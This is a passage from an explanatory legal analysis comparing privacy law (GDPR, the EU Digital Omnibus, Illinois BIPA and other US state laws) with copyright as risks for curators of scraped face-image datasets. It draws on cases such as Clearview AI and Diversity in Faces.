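The GDPR makes several allowances for scientific research. Researchers can reuse data collected for another purpose and keep it longer. They do not have to notify each person if that would take disproportionate effort, and they can refuse to erase data if erasure would seriously damage the research. EU or national law can also let them use sensitive data.

Researchers still need a lawful ground for using the data. Section 60d itself permits copying, whereas the GDPR's research provisions mostly relax duties for people who already have such a ground. In January 2024 the Italian regulator fined the city of Trento €50,000 over EU-funded research projects that had used AI to analyse street-camera recordings and social media comments. It found that the city had no adequate legal basis and had not properly anonymised the data.

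Researchers must also adopt safeguards, which include using no more personal data than they need. Publishing recognisable faces for anyone to download is hard to reconcile with that requirement, and gated access fits it better. A European curator who screens applicants may therefore be doing what data protection law requires, even if copyright law would allow the images to be shared.

### Objecting after others have copied the dataset

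People can object when an organisation uses their data on the basis of legitimate interests. The organisation must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. People can also ask for their data to be erased, and a curator who has published the data must take reasonable steps to tell other users of it about the request.

The curator of an openly published dataset such as CommonPool often doesn't know who its users are. A curator who screens applicants has their names, but still can't check whether each of them has deleted a picture.

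Finding a person's pictures in a dataset is also difficult. If a curator cannot identify the person making a request, the GDPR does not require the curator to collect more information just to answer it, so the person may have to supply a photograph or the location of the entry. Finding every picture of one face among billions of images would probably require face recognition, which creates the biometric data that the law restricts.

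Hugging Face, which distributes CommonPool, works with a Spawning AI tool that lets people search for their information and remove it. Hong and colleagues doubt that such tools amount to meaningful consent, because they leave removal to the people shown. They add that LAION's search tool, now offline, could also have helped strangers gather information about someone.

Deleting a picture from a dataset does not remove what a model has learned from it. According to Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it is insignificant. If the training was unlawful, a regulator can order the developer to erase the data, or even the model. But the GDPR does not apply to the use of an anonymous model, so a person may have no right to object to that use.

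### The changes the EU is negotiating

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, so the amendments are not yet law.

The member states' text would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to build and run AI systems. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that developers would still have to weigh those interests against those of the people affected, who could object. Sensitive data could appear in training material only incidentally. A developer who found some would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties. A company with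 a private training set could meet that last duty more easily than a curator who publishes one.

The Austrian privacy group noyb, led by the lawyer Max Schrems, reads the text differently. In *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies*, it argues that AI companies' commercial interests would generally override people's rights and that the promised safeguards already exist. noyb may overstate the change, because legitimate interest, the ground developers would rely on, still includes the balancing test. However, a regulator could find it harder to rule against a developer once the law names AI as a legitimate interest.

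Member states rejected another Commission proposal, which would have narrowed the definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The change might have helped curators argue that, for them, unnamed faces were not personal data.

The Omnibus would also add the GDPR's first definition of scientific research. The Commission's version allows research to also have a commercial aim. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) describes a dispute in Parliament over whether training an AI system can qualify, with some amendments including it and others excluding it. EU copyright law relies on the concept of research without defining it, so the outcome could eventually influence who benefits from exceptions such as section 60d. Science Europe's *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* argues for a definition based on how people carry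 out research, not on whether it is likely to produce innovation.

### Clearview AI

The best-known example of privacy law applied to scraped photographs involves Clearview AI, a New York company that collects pictures of faces from public websites and computes a code for each one. A customer uploads a photograph and receives other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages where they appeared. Judge Hamilton noted in *In re Clearview AI* (2026) that those pages can reveal someone's identity, relationships, politics and religion.

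Clearview AI's database had more than 30 billion photographs by 2024, according to the Dutch regulator's findings in Hunton's *Dutch Regulator Fines Clearview AI 30.5 Million Euros*. By October 2025 the company claimed to have more than 60 billion, noyb reports. Five European regulators have fined Clearview.

| Country | Penalty | Response |
|---|---|---|
| UK | £7.5 million (2022) | Clearview appealed, and the courts are still deciding whether UK law applies |
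| Italy | €20 million (2022) | No challenge, according to noyb |
| Greece | €20 million (2022) | No challenge, according to noyb |
| France | €20 million (2022), plus €5.2 million for non-compliance (2023) | Clearview sent no proof that it had complied |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million (2024) | Clearview filed no objection, so it cannot appeal |

The Dutch decision shows that a scraper can break several separate rules. According to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, the company had no lawful ground for using the photographs, broke the ban on using biometric data, failed to inform people properly, and did not answer two people who asked what it held about them. The regulator opened the investigation itself, though it had also received complaints.

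Collecting the money has been much harder. Clearview's chief legal officer said the Dutch decision is "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). According to Compliance Week, the company says it has no presence in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which could make Clearview's executives personally liable.

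Fines against other companies also take a long time to collect. *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Ireland's regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but received barely €20 million, partly because a court must confirm each fine first. This should give little comfort to curators based in Europe. LAION, for example, is a German association and could not ignore a German regulator as Clearview has ignored the Dutch one.

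The British case may decide how far the law reaches curators in other countries. UK law covers a foreign organisation with no British office if, for example, its use of data relates to monitoring people's behaviour in the UK. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no power to fine Clearview, but a higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025. It found that Clearview's work was related to monitoring and that serving foreign police forces did not exempt it, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

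The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026, according to Rijo's *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (2026), and has yet to give judgment. Clearview argues that it does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (2026). Even if Clearview loses, an American university that scrapes British street scenes to study object recognition would have a good argument that it is not monitoring people, and a stronger one than a curator who supplies faces to surveillance companies.

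### The American exemption for public information

The United States has no general federal privacy law. About twenty states have passed their own, and most of these laws exempt lawfully public information. California's law, for example, exempts information if a business reasonably believes that the person or widely distributed media lawfully made it public. This exemption does not cover biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge.

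These laws pose little threat to most dataset curators for other reasons too. Many exempt nonprofits and universities, or apply only to businesses above a certain size. They also largely leave enforcement to state officials, so someone who finds their face in a dataset usually cannot sue.

Hong and colleagues argue that lawmakers should rethink what counts as "publicly available", so that the exemption no longer protects indiscriminate scraping for AI. People often upload pictures of others, who may not know about it. Few people would knowingly publish personal documents like those the researchers found in CommonPool.

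Solove and Hartzog (2025) argue in *The Great Scrape* that scraping personal data conflicts with nearly all the principles behind privacy laws, such as consent, a specific purpose, collecting no more than necessary, and letting people see and delete their data. They think scrapers have avoided the consequences by treating everything public as free to take, although American courts have sometimes recognised privacy in public information. The Supreme Court, for instance, has accepted that people have an interest in keeping scattered public records obscure, even if anyone could look up each record separately.

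They also blame the websites that scrapers copy from. In their view, a site that promises to protect its users' photographs but does little to stop bots leaves "the back door wide open". They would treat protection against scraping as part of a company's duty to keep data secure.

Solove and Hartzog note that most lawsuits over scraping are between companies and depend on property or contract law. The people whose data is scraped are rarely represented.

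### The defence of scraping for research and journalism

Defenders of scraping point out that outsiders also use it to discover what companies are doing. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from official websites to test commercial software that classified faces by gender. The software misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. If the researchers had needed every politician's consent, the study might never have happened. Hong and colleagues likewise had to download strangers' résumés to show that CommonPool contained them.

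Companies can also cite privacy to keep researchers out. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who were studying political advertising with the help of volunteers. Facebook said it had to stop unauthorised scraping to comply with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC replied that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research.

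Solove and Hartzog accept much of this defence. They say a complete ban would "hobble the internet" and deprive journalists and researchers of important tools. They propose allowing scraping that serves the public interest and restricting harmful or risky uses.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about who decides what serves the public interest, and when. Researchers may drop a project if they cannot tell in advance whether a court will approve it. Wyber, writing on behalf of universities, libraries and researchers, makes a similar point about the GDPR and prefers a clear definition of research to case-by-case decisions.

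The defence also supports collecting images more strongly than publishing them. Buolamwini and Gebru needed the photographs to run their tests, and other researchers need them to check the results. Neither purpose requires giving the pictures to everyone, so a curator who fully accepts the argument for research can still choose gated access.

### How Illinois law reaches photographs

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, requires private organisations to tell people in writing and get a written release before collecting their biometric identifiers. Under the Act, these include a "scan of hand or face geometry" but not photographs.

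Companies have argued that BIPA's exclusion of photographs also covers measurements taken from them. Courts have generally disagreed. In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a federal judge held that a face template could be a biometric identifier even though Google had made it from an uploaded picture. A curator who is allowed to store photographs of Illinois residents can therefore still break BIPA by running software that measures their faces.

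The measurements may also need to be capable of identifying someone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a man who did not use Facebook but appeared in his friends' photographs, because the company could not use the code it had computed for his face to identify him. This reasoning should protect a curator who detects faces only to blur them. It is less clear how the ruling would apply to Diversity in Faces, whose measurements described faces in detail but had no names attached.

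Anyone whose rights under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) are violated can sue. Damages are up to $1,000 for a negligent violation and up to $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a new claim arises each time a company scans the same person, which could have produced very large awards. The legislature changed the law in August 2024 to allow only one recovery per person. According to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), a federal appeals court ruled in April 2026 that the limit also applies to cases that were already pending.

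The sums can still be large. In 2021, a judge approved a $650 million settlement with Facebook over a tool that suggested names for faces in users' photographs.

Clearview's settlement shows how much stronger a claim is under BIPA than under other American laws. The company could not afford a large payment, so it offered the people in its database the value of a 23% stake in itself. Illinois residents would have received ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. Hamilton wrote that the nationwide claim was speculative and agreed that the claims from the other three states were "novel and untested". The Seventh Circuit cancelled the settlement in July 2026 because nobody had separately represented the people who would get only one share. The court did not object to unequal payments in principle.

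### Why the Diversity in Faces suits failed

Two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, sued Amazon and Microsoft in 2020 in Washington State, where both companies have their headquarters. The companies had obtained copies of Diversity in Faces, IBM's dataset of measured faces, without asking for permission, and the dataset included the plaintiffs' photographs.

In October 2022 Judge James Robart ruled for both companies because too little had happened in Illinois. Illinois laws do not normally apply outside the state, so the plaintiffs had to show that the relevant conduct took place "primarily and substantially" there. People working for the companies had downloaded the dataset elsewhere, and the companies said they had found it unsuitable and not used it in their products. The main connections to Illinois were that the plaintiffs lived and had uploaded their photographs there.

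The companies therefore won because of where they acted, not because the photographs were public or research was exempt. A company that downloaded the same dataset in Chicago, or measured the faces of people who were in Illinois at the time, would have been in a much weaker position. Amazon faces a class action of the latter kind over a virtual try-on tool for shoppers. A federal appeals court allowed it to proceed on behalf of people who had used the tool in Illinois, according to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class* (2025).

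The rulings make BIPA less of a legal risk for curators outside Illinois. Anyone scraping the web will collect some images of Illinois residents, but those images alone may not be enough for a claim if the curator does all the work in another state.

### Privacy and copyright compared

The table compares the two legal risks for a curator who scrapes photographs of people.

| | Copyright | GDPR | BIPA | Most other state privacy laws |
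|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | The rights holder | The person shown, or a regulator | The person shown | Usually only state officials |
| Possible cost | In the US, $750 to $30,000 per registered work, or up to $150,000 if wilful | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is higher, plus compensation | Up to $1,000 or $5,000 per person | Civil penalties, which vary by state |
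| Finding oneself in the data | Easier: owners know their pictures and can search for them | Hard, but a regulator can investigate without a complaint | Hard | Hard |
| Is research excused? | Often in the EU; in the US it depends on fair use | Partly: a lawful ground is still necessary | No general exemption | Often, through exemptions for universities or public information |

Individual compensation under the GDPR is usually small. In a 2024 case about scraped details of Facebook users, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of personal data can be enough for compensation, and suggested that €100 might be appropriate. The claim was against Facebook for failing to protect the data, not against the scrapers.

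BIPA and US copyright law can lead to damages of similar size. A company that negligently measured the faces of 10,000 Illinois residents could owe up to $10 million under BIPA, or $1,000 per person, though a judge can award less. A curator who infringed 10,000 registered photographs by different owners would normally owe between $7.5 million, or $750 per photograph, and $300 million. Unlike copyright owners, people suing under BIPA don't have to register anything first.

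BIPA may also not apply to some institutions that build research datasets. It excludes state and local government agencies and exempts financial institutions, which can include universities that handle student loans. Courts have dismissed claims against several private universities under the financial institution exemption.

In the EU, privacy is probably a greater legal risk than copyright for a research curator whose dataset contains recognisable people. Copyright law has exceptions for text and data mining, and LAION has won twice by relying on them. The GDPR has no equivalent permission, and photographs of strangers raise problems under both its balancing test and its rules on sensitive data. This comparison is only moderately certain, because regulators have concentrated on companies such as Clearview, and the Omnibus could make AI training easier to justify. For a company that posts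 stock photographs online, copyright may be just as serious a risk.

Privacy is clearly a greater risk than copyright for a company that measures faces in Illinois to identify people. BIPA probably does not apply to a curator who only publishes photographs or links, and copyright matters more there. The hardest cases involve curators who measure faces in another state. The Amazon and Microsoft rulings help these curators but do not bind other courts.

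In most other US states, copyright is the greater risk, and this is the most certain of the three conclusions. Owners of registered photographs can sue for substantial sums, while the people shown usually cannot sue under their state's privacy law. Texas is a partial exception because its biometric law allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, though only the attorney general can bring a case. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay the state $1.4 billion over face recognition.
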